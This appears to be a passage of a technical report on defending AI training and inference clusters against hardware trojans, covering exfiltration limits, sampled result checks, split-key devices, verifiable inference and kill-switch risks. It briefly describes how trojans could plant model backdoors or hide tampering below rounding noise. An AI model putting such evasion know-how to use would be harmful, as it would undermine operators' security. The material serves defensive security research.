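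Sampling catches sustained corruption quickly. Suppose 50,000 accelerators each perform 1,000 matrix products per second and a trojan corrupts one product in a million. The cluster then produces 50 wrong products every second, and a 1% sample will almost certainly catch one within ten seconds. Sampling is far slower against the random timers described earlier. If a timer fires on one chip in the cluster every 20 days and corrupts a single product, it would take 25 years to produce the 459 errors that give a 1% sample a 99% chance of catching one.

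If a cluster rechecks a random 1% of its answers, an attacker who needs only one wrong answer has a 99% chance of escaping detection. Checking a larger share of all answers would add a lot of computation, so the builder should concentrate checks on the results that matter most. If one answer in a thousand approves a payment or a change to security software, checking all of those on another supplier's chip adds only about 0.1% to the work. The operator also has to hold these answers until the check finishes, because finding an error afterwards may be too late.

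This works less well for training, because nobody knows in advance which step will matter. The selection must also be unpredictable to the accelerator. If sampled work arrived in a recognisable form, for example with a request for 32-bit output, a trojan could detect it and behave correctly.

### Errors that stay in the weights

Accidental corruption during training often does little harm. In Ma and colleagues' pretraining tests, the loss was nearly identical on the faulty machines and the healthy one, even as the weights drifted apart. When the team fine-tuned an existing model on six question-answering tasks, most results from faulty machines were about as good as those from healthy hardware. The faulty machines also changed the answers no more than reshuffling the training data did.

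The exception was one machine where the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on one task, and the finished model got every test question wrong. Earlier jumps on other machines did no lasting harm because training had time to recover. A complete failure like this is easy to notice. The steady loss in the other tests is more worrying for security, because an operator who watches only the loss can miss corruption.

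Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted different calculations in two small models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters, to see which errors fade. Most errors in the forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, disturbed the loss at once and then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model pays attention to, disturbed the loss only slightly at first but left the largest difference at the end. If this also holds for large models, cross-supplier checks should cover a larger fraction of the query and key calculations than of the others.

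These experiments injected random errors, but an attacker would want a particular result, such as a model that writes insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. Attackers have put such backdoors into models by poisoning the training data, and a trojan could in principle do the same by altering the gradients, which would leave no trace in the data. Creating a backdoor this way would be much harder than changing one answer, because a small circuit would have to push a very large number of weights in a consistent direction over many training steps. None of the three demonstrated trojans was built to do this.

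Robust gradient aggregation is a common proposal for protecting training against faulty machines. The system takes the median of the replicas' gradients, or discards the extremes, instead of averaging them all. If five replicas report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 50, the average is 10.8 but the median is 1.0, so the faulty replica has no effect. If three of the five share a trojan and report 50, the median is also 50, and the system would treat the two correct replicas as faulty. Xia and colleagues' monitor, which compares each worker with the median of the others, has the same weakness. If 60% of a cluster's accelerators come from one supplier, a trojan in that supplier's design affects a majority of them.

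An operator who finds corrupted training steps has to replace the chips and also restore the model from a checkpoint saved before the first error. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly disturbs the loss in only one step in 10,000 can contaminate ten or more checkpoints before anyone sees it. Operators who delete old checkpoints to save space may have no clean one left.

If the chips had a trojan from the first day of training, every checkpoint may be corrupted. The builder can prepare by recording randomly chosen steps in full, including the starting weights, data and resulting gradients. Chips from another supplier can recalculate those steps years later, even if the builder had no second supplier during training. For a trillion-parameter model, each record could take up several terabytes, so 100 records would fill hundreds of terabytes. A company that trains such models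 can afford this storage, but checking 100 steps out of a million would reveal only corruption that continued through much of the run. If the check finds corruption, the owner may have to retrain the model from the beginning.

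## The trusted parts every defense depends on

Every defense relies on at least one trusted part, a component that must not be compromised for the defense to work. For example, recalculating old training steps helps only if the machine that recalculates them is not compromised.

| Defense | Trusted part | What a trojan there could do | Smallest practical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | The encryptor at each end | Leak keys or readable data | A circuit in each accelerator, or a box at the edge of the building |
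| Upload limit | The device that slows or counts outgoing data | Let the weights out, or cut off all output | A counter or a slow cable |
| Replay checks on answers | The gateway that logs answers and the server that reruns them | Approve altered answers | A machine that can run the whole model |
| Checks on arithmetic | The machine that recalculates or compares results | Approve wrong results | A small processor, for sampled matrix products |
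| Staggered power cuts | The rack's power controller | Skip the cuts, or switch off every rack | A mechanical timer |
| Random sampling | The scheduler that assigns checks | Reveal which work will go unchecked | A few random-number chips |

The last column matters most, because a builder can inspect a small part, make it on an old process or buy it from several suppliers. This is harder for the server that reruns answers, because it needs its own modern accelerators to run the whole model.

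### When the guard comes from the same foundry

If the device that enforces the upload limit contains chips from the same foundry as the accelerators, an attacker who controls that foundry can alter both. The builder could add a second device to watch the first, but the attacker might have altered its chips too. The defense must therefore rely on some part that the attacker could not have altered, or one that could do no harm even if altered.

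In the illustrative figures used earlier for supplier mixing, an accelerator supplier has a 7.85% chance of being compromised. If it is, the chance that a limiter from the same foundry is compromised too is 0.0324 ÷ 0.0785, or about 41%, compared with 7.85% for a limiter from a separate foundry.

The 41% may be too high for an ordinary part. A foundry that makes a general-purpose microcontroller doesn't know which few of the millions it sells will guard a cluster. Programmable chips are even harder to target, because the builder loads the circuit after delivery. But a crude trojan that just stops the chip would work wherever the chip was used.

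The limiter also handles data from the chips it guards against. A trojan in an accelerator could put a code in its output that makes a matching trojan in the limiter stop counting. Tests of the limiter alone would be very unlikely to include that code.

Monitors built into the accelerator make the problem worse, because a foundry-level attacker could alter them along with the rest of the chip. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters and a small detector to an accelerator design to spot attacks that flip bits of a model's weights in memory. The monitor takes up less than 4% of the chip's area and slows the model by about 10%. It detected up to 98% of attacks on image models and 74% to 95% on language models. This is a sensible defense against someone who disturbs the memory from outside.

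### What the SL5 draft trusts

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues places many of its protections inside the accelerator. These include encryption key storage (SC-28(3)), isolation of memory from the host (SC-49), attestation (IA-3), and checks on start-up code, firmware and programs (SI-7(9), SI-7(10) and SI-7(15)).

Attestation is a signed report of the firmware a chip is running. As the chip starts up, it calculates a fingerprint of each piece of firmware. It then signs the fingerprints with a secret key held in its hardware, and a remote server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

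A passing result shows that a chip with the right key reported the right fingerprints. An accelerator with a trojan in its circuitry can pass without faking its report, because the fingerprints cover only firmware. A more elaborate trojan could run altered firmware and report the approved fingerprints. A trojan could also undermine the signature checks and memory isolation by making the chip accept unsigned code or letting the host read protected memory.

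The draft gives the example of identity keys embedded during manufacturing and calls the resulting identity unforgeable. That is true only if nobody at the factory copied the keys. Anyone with a copy could make other hardware pass as a genuine accelerator. A chip that generates its own key after delivery would avoid this, but a trojan could make that key predictable.

These features are still worth having because they protect against a compromised host or a software intruder, both of which are probably more common than a compromised foundry. But a builder shouldn't count them as defenses against a trojan in the same chip.

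The draft's other main protections don't rely on the accelerator. The air gap (SC-7) is the absence of a cable, and the shielding (PE-19(1) and SA-4) is largely a metal enclosure. The cap on outgoing data (SC-7(10)) is also enforced outside the accelerator, but it needs a device to enforce it, and the draft doesn't specify how to establish that this device can be trusted. SC-29, which requires different suppliers, covers only the encryptors between buildings. A builder could therefore meet SC-29 and still enforce the cap with a single device made at the same foundry as the accelerators.

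Adding the limiter to SC-29's list would fix this. SA-20 and SR-11 could also help. SA-20 covers custom development of critical components when the supply chain risk is unacceptable, and a limiter is simple enough to custom-build. SR-11 mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry program, although Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only for government contracts.

### Counters and slow cables

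A cap of one gigabyte a day is 8 billion bits, so a 33-bit counter can enforce it. A chip that does little else needs perhaps a few hundred logic gates and could be manufactured on a decades-old process. Many more companies can make such a chip than can make an accelerator.

A small chip is also practical to inspect, since imaging one would take a day or two at the rates described earlier. That method missed none of the changes planted on the three older processes. Imaging destroys the chip, but the builder needs only a few limiters and can use up part of a batch. Imaging a random 50 chips from a batch of 100 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one altered chip if ten are altered, but only a 50% chance if one is. Because sampling can miss a rare altered chip, the builder should put two limiters from different foundries in series, although either one could then cut off the cluster's output.

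A slow cable needs no counter, but its rated speed isn't a physical limit. The same copper wire can carry far more than 115,200 bits per second if the devices at both ends run faster. A filter that blocks high frequencies sets a firmer limit. The most data that a line can carry per second is

*B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of frequencies that gets through, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Sending 115,200 two-level pulses per second needs at least 57,600 hertz. On a very clean line, with a ratio of one million, that range could carry about 1.1 million bits per second, or ten times the intended rate. The attacker would need an altered receiver outside the cluster to use the extra capacity. A cautious builder can add noise to the line or set the cap with the higher figure in mind.

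Power cuts can rely on equally simple parts. At 72 accelerators per rack, 100,000 accelerators fill about 1,400 racks, so restarting each rack weekly means 200 restarts a day. Mechanical timers could do this, or a few technicians could by hand.

### Keys split between suppliers

A device that holds encryption keys has to compute with them, so a simple counter is not enough. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built Myst, a key-storage device that keeps its keys secret as long as at least one chip in each group is uncompromised, even if nobody knows which one (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017).

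Each chip in a group picks a random secret share and calculates a matching public value. The full secret key is the sum of these shares and never exists in one place. The chips add up their public values to get the public key. Before revealing its public value, each chip sends the others a fingerprint of it, so no chip can wait for the others' values and then choose its own to control the total. To decrypt a message, each chip does part of the calculation with its own share.

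The prototype's 120 smart-card chips, arranged in 40 groups of three, performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, and enlarging a group to as many as ten chips slowed it by less than 1%, because the chips work in parallel. Generating a new key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each chip added.

If *k* suppliers each have an independent chance *e* of being compromised, then the chance that the group is secure is

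1 − *e*ᵏ

With *e* at 7.85%, three suppliers with separate foundries would all be compromised about 0.05% of the time, compared with about 3% if they shared a foundry. The lower figure depends on the suppliers being independent, which is easier to achieve here than for accelerators. Mavroudis and colleagues list NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung and Infineon among the smart-card makers that own foundries.

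Myst is weak against a kill switch. If every chip in a group must take part, any one supplier can stop the group. Having 40 groups doesn't help, because the same supplier's chips are in all of them. Letting any two of three chips complete a decryption would keep the group working if one supplier's chips stopped, but two colluding suppliers could then reconstruct the key.

Myst is fast enough for a cluster's long-term keys. If each of 100,000 accelerators needed one decryption a day to receive a fresh short-lived key, the prototype could do all the decryptions in just over five minutes. A compromised host with permission to use the device could still use it to decrypt data, but couldn't extract the long-term key.

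The scheduler can use the same exchange of fingerprints to choose which work to check. Chips from several suppliers each commit to a random number and then reveal it, and the sum of the numbers determines the choice. The choice is unpredictable if at least one chip is honest. A chip could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the others, so the operator should treat a refusal as a fault.

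### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Large calculations don't fit on trusted old hardware. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) found that one multiplication took about 1,000 times as much energy on a 350-nanometre process as on a 45-nanometre one. They designed Zebra, in which a slow chip from a trusted foundry checks the work of a fast chip from an untrusted foundry.

Zebra treats the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. After the fast chip returns an output, the slow chip queries it about a random combination of the values in the final layer. Their exchange reduces the claim about that layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on until the claim is about the input, which the slow chip can check itself. If the output is false, the fast chip has to return false values for earlier layers too, and the random queries almost always expose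 them. Freivalds' check uses randomness in a similar way but covers only one matrix product at a time.

For a calculation with *d* layers of *G* operations each and |*y*| output values, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than

(⌈log₂ |*y*|⌉ + 5*d* log₂ *G*) / |*F*|

where |*F*| is the size of the number system. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, as many outputs, and |*F*| near 2⁶¹, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. It holds however much computing power the fast chip has.

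The figures come from simulated designs and a cost model, since the team didn't manufacture the chips. Zebra could be more efficient than a 350-nanometre chip that did the whole calculation alone, but only if the untrusted chip's manufacturing process was more than a decade newer and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations. The advantage was then about two- or threefold. Even so, Zebra was orders of magnitude less efficient than running the calculation unchecked on the fast chip. In one example, the slow chip's arithmetic used 270 times as much energy as the fast chip's.

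Those figures leave out the work of preparing the fresh secret data that the slow chip needs for each check. At 10,000 checks per second, the chip would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) points out that cost calculations for verifiable chips ignore this preparation. Wahby and colleagues had earlier argued that the preparation becomes negligible when a few thousand checking chips share it.

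Zebra also assumes that the fast chip can communicate only with its checker, and isolating it this way may require a separate power supply and shielding. Zebra protects only against wrong results, so a fast chip that stops answering still stops the work. The design may also need a kill switch in the checker to respond to bad answers.

### Which of these scale to large models

The counter and the slow cable scale easily because they do the same simple job whatever the size of the model. Myst scales for cryptographic keys. Proving that a model's output is correct is much harder, but it now takes far less computation than it used to. In 2016, Wahby and colleagues estimated that producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much computation as the calculation being proved.

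Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reduced this to between 41 and 50 times for a 32-billion-parameter language model. On one GPU, processing 4,096 tokens took 1.86 seconds and proving the result took 92.5 seconds, at a cost of about 6 cents. One processor core could check the proof in 19 seconds. A trusted older processor 50 times slower would need about 16 minutes, if it had enough memory.

With that much overhead, a busy cluster cannot prove every answer. Proving a random 1% would increase the work by as much as 50%, and proving 0.1% would increase it by as much as 5%. The operator can keep the sample unpredictable by choosing it after the gateway has recorded the answers. The untrusted accelerators can produce the proofs, because they have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for a wrong answer.

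Unlike a second supplier's accelerator, the checker doesn't need a copy of the weights. It should still sit inside the cluster, because Sable's proofs reveal a little about the model, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct it. Each proof for 4,096 tokens is also about 141 megabytes, so a cap of one gigabyte a day would let only seven leave the cluster daily.

Sable requires the model to run entirely in whole numbers, with fixed rules for rounding. This raised the 32-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by 8.3%. In a busy service, the model generated text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version.

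Whole-number arithmetic might be worth adopting even without the proofs. It would remove the rounding differences that make results from different suppliers' chips harder to compare and help attackers hide tampering from replay checks. Each supplier's chips would need software that follows exactly the same rules, and Solberg tested only Nvidia hardware.

Solberg describes a proof system for larger models, Anthropic's FlashProve. It proves a 400-billion-parameter model's computation at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, without revealing the weights. It handles passages of 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof confirms only the token that follows the passage.

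Proving that training was done correctly is much further from practical. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as running the step, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead proves how well a finished model scores on test inputs that an auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and under half a second to check. This would reveal broad damage from corrupted training, but not a backdoor that the auditor's inputs never trigger.

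Checking only part of the calculation takes far less time than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the machine commits to a fingerprint of all its intermediate values, then reveals the values along a sampled path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof with an older system. The guarantee is much weaker because the check misses errors away from the sampled path, so the method is better suited to detecting widespread corruption than a single altered answer.

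A builder who trusts the host processor can use it as the checker. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the protected area of an Intel processor to check a GPU's work on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. With 6,000-token prompts, the first word of the answer arrived 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as when the processor did all the work. That gain is small given that the GPU has roughly 100 times the processor's raw computing power, and a major reason is the time spent moving data between the two chips. The trusted part is also a large modern processor, which nobody could inspect as they could a counter. Its main attraction is that Intel makes many of its server processors in its own factories, so the processor and the accelerators may come from different foundries.

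None of these checks stops an accelerator from reading the weights. Myst's approach could in principle, if chips from different suppliers each held only a random-looking share of the weights and calculated on the shares together. No single supplier's chips would then hold the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that a method of this kind processed one input with a 7-billion-parameter model about 15 times as fast as the best full proof. If that proof took roughly the 388 seconds measured for the older system, the shared calculation would still take about 26 seconds, which is far too slow for a cluster's ordinary work.

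## Which combinations cover which payloads, and what none contains

Checks on results don't stop a chip from reading the weights, and every other defense has a similar gap. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) describes one in programmable chips. Engineers can buy three versions of a circuit from different vendors and take a majority vote on their outputs. The vote corrects wrong results, but any of the three can still leak information. The paper adds that engineers usually design such systems for only one or a few kinds of trojan.

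A builder therefore has to combine defenses. In the table, "covers" means a defense prevents most of the serious harm from a payload if the condition holds and the trusted part is uncompromised. "Partly covers" means it stops only some versions of the payload. The ratings are estimates, not measurements.

| Defense | Kill switch | Exfiltration | Result corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Makes worse, if separate encryptors can cut the link | Partly covers: trojans in switches and cables | Partly covers: changes made in transit |
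| Supplier mixing | Partly covers, if foundries and switches are separate too | Makes worse, unless no supplier's chips hold the whole model | Makes worse, unless the builder compares results |
| Air gap | Partly covers: commands sent over a network | Partly covers: drives, boards and radio remain | Partly covers: commands sent over a network |
| Upload limit | No effect | Covers full weights, if normal output is small | No effect |
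| Output replay | No effect | Partly covers: data hidden in answers | Partly covers, if the replaying chips lack the trojan |
| Shielding | Partly covers: radio triggers | Partly covers: radio leaks | Partly covers: radio triggers |
| Power cycling | Partly covers: timers that lose their count | No effect | Partly covers: timers that lose their count |
| Spares | Partly covers, if they come from another foundry | No effect while switched off | Partly covers: little-used chips reveal errors from wear |
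| Cross-supplier comparison | No effect | Makes worse: more chips read the weights | Covers frequent errors larger than rounding differences |
| Algebraic checks | No effect | Makes worse, slightly: the checker reads some weights | Partly covers: wrong matrix products |

Nothing in the table fully covers a kill switch. Stolen data has to cross a boundary that the builder controls, and another machine can recalculate a suspicious result. But a timer inside a chip can trigger a kill switch without any outside signal, and no external device can make a dead chip work, so the builder can only limit how much of the fleet stops at once.

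### The smallest useful combinations

The smallest useful defense against a kill switch is supplier mixing with two foundries, as long as each half of the fleet has its own switches, network cards and power controllers. In the earlier example with 100,000 accelerators, at least 40,000 keep running if one supplier's chips stop. A builder with only one supplier can still use staggered power cuts, which are cheap but stop only the simpler timers.

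An upload limit is enough to protect the full weights of a model used for internal research from exfiltration, provided that every cable out of the building passes through the limiter and the operator destroys the storage on any hardware that leaves. A large public service is much harder to protect. Even with output replay, a thief who compresses the weights 100-fold could steal a 1-terabyte model in as little as 20 days from a service that produces 100 billion words a day.

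To defend against result corruption, the builder needs to recalculate a random sample of the work on another supplier's chips. A builder with only one supplier has a weaker option. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) proposes running different versions of a program on the same processor and taking a majority vote over three runs. A trigger that depends on the exact sequence of instructions may appear in only one version, but a trigger in the input would reach all three. The method also triples the work for anything the builder checks.

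The smallest combination that covers all three payloads is supplier mixing, an upload limit and cross-supplier comparison. Without a second supplier, one trojan could stop the whole fleet, and the builder would have no independent chips for comparison. Without the limit, the second supplier would give thieves another way to reach the weights. Without comparison, either supplier's chips could return wrong answers unnoticed.

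Shielding is probably the best fourth measure, because radio signals bypass the limiter. Link encryption would be next, since it reduces the number of parts that can read the weights.

### An example cluster

Thiergart and colleagues write their draft mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. They expect such models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers, which makes a strict upload limit easier to accept.

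Suppose such a company builds the cluster from 60,000 accelerators from supplier A and 40,000 from supplier B. The suppliers use different foundries, and each brand has its own racks and network. The company encrypts the links, cuts the power to each rack once a week and rechecks some of each brand's work on the other. All data leaving the site passes through two simple limiters in series, which allow 27 megabytes a day. That is enough for about 4.5 million words, but a thief would need a year to get a 1-terabyte model out, even with 100-fold compression.

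The racks have the 100 decibels of shielding the draft requires. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, a trojan could still send about 2 megabytes a day by radio, which is less than a tenth of the upload limit.

All the costs below are estimates. The encryption figure comes from tests on a single server, and the board figure is based on an assumed failure rate of 3% of accelerators a year and an assumed replacement cost of $40,000 each.

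| Measure | What the company gives up | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Link encryption | Training speed | 10% to 13% |
| Weekly power cuts | Running time | 0.3% |
| Rechecking training steps | Computing power | 1.6% |
| Keeping the brands apart | Size of the largest training run | 40% |
| Destroying failed boards | Warranty replacements | Up to $120 million a year |

The first three measures together take 12% to 15% of the cluster's computing power. At the same price per accelerator, that is $470 million to $590 million of hardware. The largest training run would have the computing power of 52,000 to 54,000 unencrypted accelerators, about half that of an undivided cluster.

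The company might try to recover some of this by training across both brands. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system, but only with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. *HetCCL* (2026) describes communication between GPUs of different brands as a serious difficulty in training large models, partly because each vendor's hardware needs different programming.

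Even if the speed holds up for larger models, a joint run needs a network that connects the two halves, and a kill switch in that network could stop the run. Wrong gradients from one brand's chips would also enter the weights that the other brand's chips use. The company could accept these risks for an occasional urgent run if it saves checkpoints that either brand can load and can disconnect the halves quickly.

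Checking results also takes engineering work that the table leaves out. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) points out that checksums need extra memory access, which is already the bottleneck when a model generates text, and that adding them everywhere means modifying many low-level programs by hand. The company would have to do much of this work twice, because A's and B's chips run different software. It could save effort by checking only selected layers, as the paper proposes, but a trojan could then corrupt the unchecked layers without being detected.

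The inconvenience may be harder to accept than the lost computing power. Under the draft, researchers can't write and run code interactively on machines that hold protected weights. They have to get each program tested and signed first. The draft also bans cameras and microphones from the secure areas.

Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities able to resist the most capable states would need tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Most of that money would pay for protection against other threats, such as spies, break-ins and software attacks. Trojan defenses would add fairly little to the cost for a company already planning such a site, but they would be hard to justify on their own.

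### Where the defenses conflict

**More suppliers mean more chips that can leak.** Beaumont and colleagues designed a system called SAFER PATH in 2012 that runs the same program on processors from several vendors. Mavroudis and colleagues object that copying a calculation onto different chips does nothing to keep its data secret. Their own key-storage device, Myst, makes the conflict precise. Suppose a key is divided among *t* chips, and any *k* of them can use it together. Then the group can tolerate:

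- *k* − 1 malicious chips before the key leaks;
- *t* − *k* malicious chips before the group stops working.

Protection against leaks and protection against shutdowns always add up to *t* − 1, so increasing one reduces the other by the same amount. Only adding chips from more suppliers can improve both.

The same arithmetic applies to models if each supplier counts as one chip. In an ordinary fleet with two suppliers, either one's chips can run the model alone (*t* = 2, *k* = 1), so the fleet survives one shutdown but no leaks. If the builder strictly splits the model between the two suppliers (*k* = 2), the fleet survives one leak but no shutdowns. To survive one shutdown and one leak, the fleet needs three suppliers, any two of which can run the model together.

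The builder could arrange this by cutting the model into three parts and giving each supplier's chips a different pair of parts. Any two suppliers' chips would then hold the whole model, but no single supplier's chips would. With the illustrative 7.85% risk per supplier and separate foundries, an attacker would have about a 1.8% chance of being able to steal the full model and the same chance of being able to shut it down. In an ordinary fleet with two suppliers, the chance of theft is 15.1%.

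Under this arrangement, one compromised supplier would still expose two-thirds of the weights, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of the three is compromised. The builder would also need three makers of top accelerators, each using a different foundry, and these may not exist.

**A verifying server holds another copy of the weights.** Theft from this server is easier to prevent because it needs to send out very little. Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking all its output except its decision about each answer. If it sends one bit for each of a million answers a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model through those decisions would take more than 200 years, even with 100-fold compression.

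Another suggestion is to run several verifying servers, each isolated from the others and managed by a separate team. This helps against software intruders and dishonest staff but does little against a foundry-level attacker if all the servers use the same chips.

Choosing chips for the verifying server involves another tradeoff. A second supplier's chips are better at catching wrong answers, but they round differently, which would probably cause more mismatches between honest answers, and a thief could hide data among those mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat such mismatches as a property of the whole hardware and software setup, and recommend calibrating the monitor separately for each deployment. In their tests, calibration took only 250 responses per model.

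A builder could replay some answers on the same brand of chip that produced them and some on another brand. Replaying on the same brand is a cleaner test for hidden data, since a trojan in both servers would have to hide exactly the same bits twice to pass. Replaying on the other brand is a better test for wrong answers.

**Encryption hides the contents of traffic from monitors.** The upload limit still works, but the operator loses early warning of an accelerator that is collecting weights. The operator could partly make up for this by tracking how much data each pair of accelerators exchanges and investigating traffic between any pair that has no reason to communicate.

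Isolation slows repair because the draft requires cleared staff to escort every visiting technician and two authorised people to be present at all times. This is manageable for ordinary breakdowns, since 3,000 failed accelerators a year is about eight a day. But replacing all 60,000 of A's accelerators would mean refitting 833 racks. With enough escorts for ten teams, each refitting two racks a day, the work would take six weeks. With enough for 50 teams, it would take less than nine days.

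Diagnosis is also harder. A manufacturer studying a failed accelerator would normally ask for a copy of its memory. A full copy from a Rubin GPU is 288 gigabytes, which would take 29 years to send under the 27-megabyte daily limit, and it might contain weights. The manufacturer's engineers would have to come to the site instead.

### An attacker with two payloads

Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want either to acquire advanced AI models or to keep rivals from having them. A trojan with two payloads could do both. It would leak the weights for as long as possible, and the attacker would trigger a kill switch once the owner discovered the theft.

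This changes how the owner should respond to an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues list sensible steps, including limiting suspicious accounts, contacting their users and isolating the affected machines. But an attacker outside the building might notice any of these and send the shutdown command. A trojan might also fire without a command if a signal it checks for stops arriving.

The owner should therefore prepare before doing anything visible. In the example cluster, the company would:

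1. copy the latest checkpoints to storage that doesn't depend on the suspect chips;
2. make sure that the keys to those checkpoints are available elsewhere;
3. move essential work to the other supplier's half and disconnect the two halves;
4. cut off the suspect half's inputs and outputs together.

The upload limit makes this delay acceptable, because a thief could take at most 27 megabytes during a day of preparation, or about 0.3% of a 1-terabyte model compressed to 10 gigabytes. A public service that sends out 17 gigabytes a day could lose the whole compressed model in that time, so its owner would have to cut the connection at once and accept the risk of a shutdown.

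A second payload also weakens deterrence. Rinberg and colleagues argue that random checks can discourage theft even if they catch only some of it, as long as the penalty for getting caught is severe enough. With a hidden kill switch, catching the thief can harm the owner too. A company with no other chips might let a slow leak continue, because stopping it could mean losing its whole fleet for six months.

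An owner who has discovered a trojan could no longer trust the chips with valuable weights, but could still use them for less sensitive work, or keep them running behind a very strict limit until replacements arrive. A kill switch that destroys the chips does further harm by removing these options.

An attacker could also combine a kill switch with result corruption and destroy the chips before the owner learns which results were wrong. The example cluster is fairly well prepared for this, because if it has recorded randomly chosen training steps in full, supplier B's chips can recalculate them after supplier A's are destroyed.

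### What remains

Some threats get past even the example cluster. One possible response is a stricter cluster with no electronic outputs, where people read the results on screens inside the building and carry nothing out. This would contain only some of the remaining threats.

**A common cause across all suppliers.** If an attacker has trojans in both A's and B's chips, a kill switch can stop the whole cluster. In the illustrative figures, the chance of this is 0.6% with separate foundries and 3.2% with a shared one. The best reason to discount it is that the attacker would need to get different trojans into two designs, through separate sets of insiders, and keep both secret. That would stop most attackers, but it is less reassuring against the opponents Thiergart and colleagues consider, who could spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation.

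If every current supplier is compromised, removing the cluster's outputs would still prevent theft, because no data could leave however many chips have a trojan. It would not prevent a shutdown, because a kill switch needs a trigger but no output. A reserve of retired accelerators might help more, since chips from several years ago may predate the attacker's access to the foundry.

**Compromised trusted parts.** The upload limiter is one of the less worrying trusted parts, because the builder can inspect it and both limiters in the example would have to fail before data could leave freely. If each has an independent 7.85% risk of failing, the chance that both fail is about 0.6%, and inspection should lower it further.

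The machines that recheck results are too complex for this kind of inspection. The best argument for trusting them is that an attacker would need to compromise both them and the accelerators, which makes this mostly a version of the common-cause problem. A cluster with no outputs wouldn't need a limiter, so there would be no limiter that could contain a trojan, but its operators would still have to trust the machines that check its results.

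**Some secrets are small enough to pass any usable limit.** A 60-kilobyte description of a training method would fit into the example cluster's daily limit 450 times, and an encryption key is only 32 bytes. Careful handling of keys solves much of the problem, and a simple trojan would have difficulty recognising a valuable document. But a trojan that lets in a software intruder would still expose research secrets.

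A cluster with no electronic outputs would prevent almost all exfiltration, although a person could still memorise a key or a research idea. A less extreme version would let staff read the results and retype up to 1,000 words a day on an outside computer. If a thief could hide 0.03 bits in each token, the rate that went undetected in the replay test, a 256-bit key would take about six days to leak. Changing the keys every day would therefore make most stolen keys useless. This might suit a small research project, but few companies would run a large cluster this way.

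**Rare errors within rounding noise.** A trojan could make changes too small for the checks to distinguish from ordinary rounding, or corrupt a single answer that nobody happens to check. Such small changes probably matter little in any one decision, because if one can tip a model from "approve" to "reject", the two were nearly tied and ordinary rounding could have tipped it too. They matter more if the trojan always pushes in the same direction, but averaging many checks can reveal a steady push.

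A large error in a single unchecked answer is more dangerous, and checks with less overhead don't necessarily help. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tested a check that uses a mathematical limit on the size of a result. In ordinary layers, the check detected faults about as well as checksums did, with much less overhead. But it was designed for accidental faults, and an attacker could choose a wrong answer that stays below the limit.

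Removing the outputs doesn't help here, because people inside the building would still act on the wrong results. Switching both brands to identical whole-number arithmetic would help, because any difference between their results would then reveal an error. The company would also have to check all the work, not just a sample. If the two brands are equally fast, B's 40,000 accelerators could recheck the work of 40,000 of A's. The cluster would then produce 40,000 accelerators' worth of fully checked work instead of 100,000 accelerators' worth of mostly unchecked work. That might be reasonable for a system that controls weapons or a power grid, but not for most training.

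**Destroyed chips that cannot be replaced.** If a government ordered the attack, it could also stop its foundries from selling replacements, and other foundries might have no spare capacity. A company that can wait could reasonably accept this risk, mainly because the example cluster would still have at least 40,000 accelerators and the attacker would have used up a weapon that works only once. The risk is harder to accept if a rival with a full fleet could gain a decisive lead in the meantime.

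Removing a cluster's outputs would not stop a kill switch, and the isolation would slow repairs. The company could keep 10,000 of its accelerators switched off, which would protect them from some triggers but not from one set to a date. At $40,000 each, that would tie up $400 million of hardware and a tenth of the cluster's capacity.
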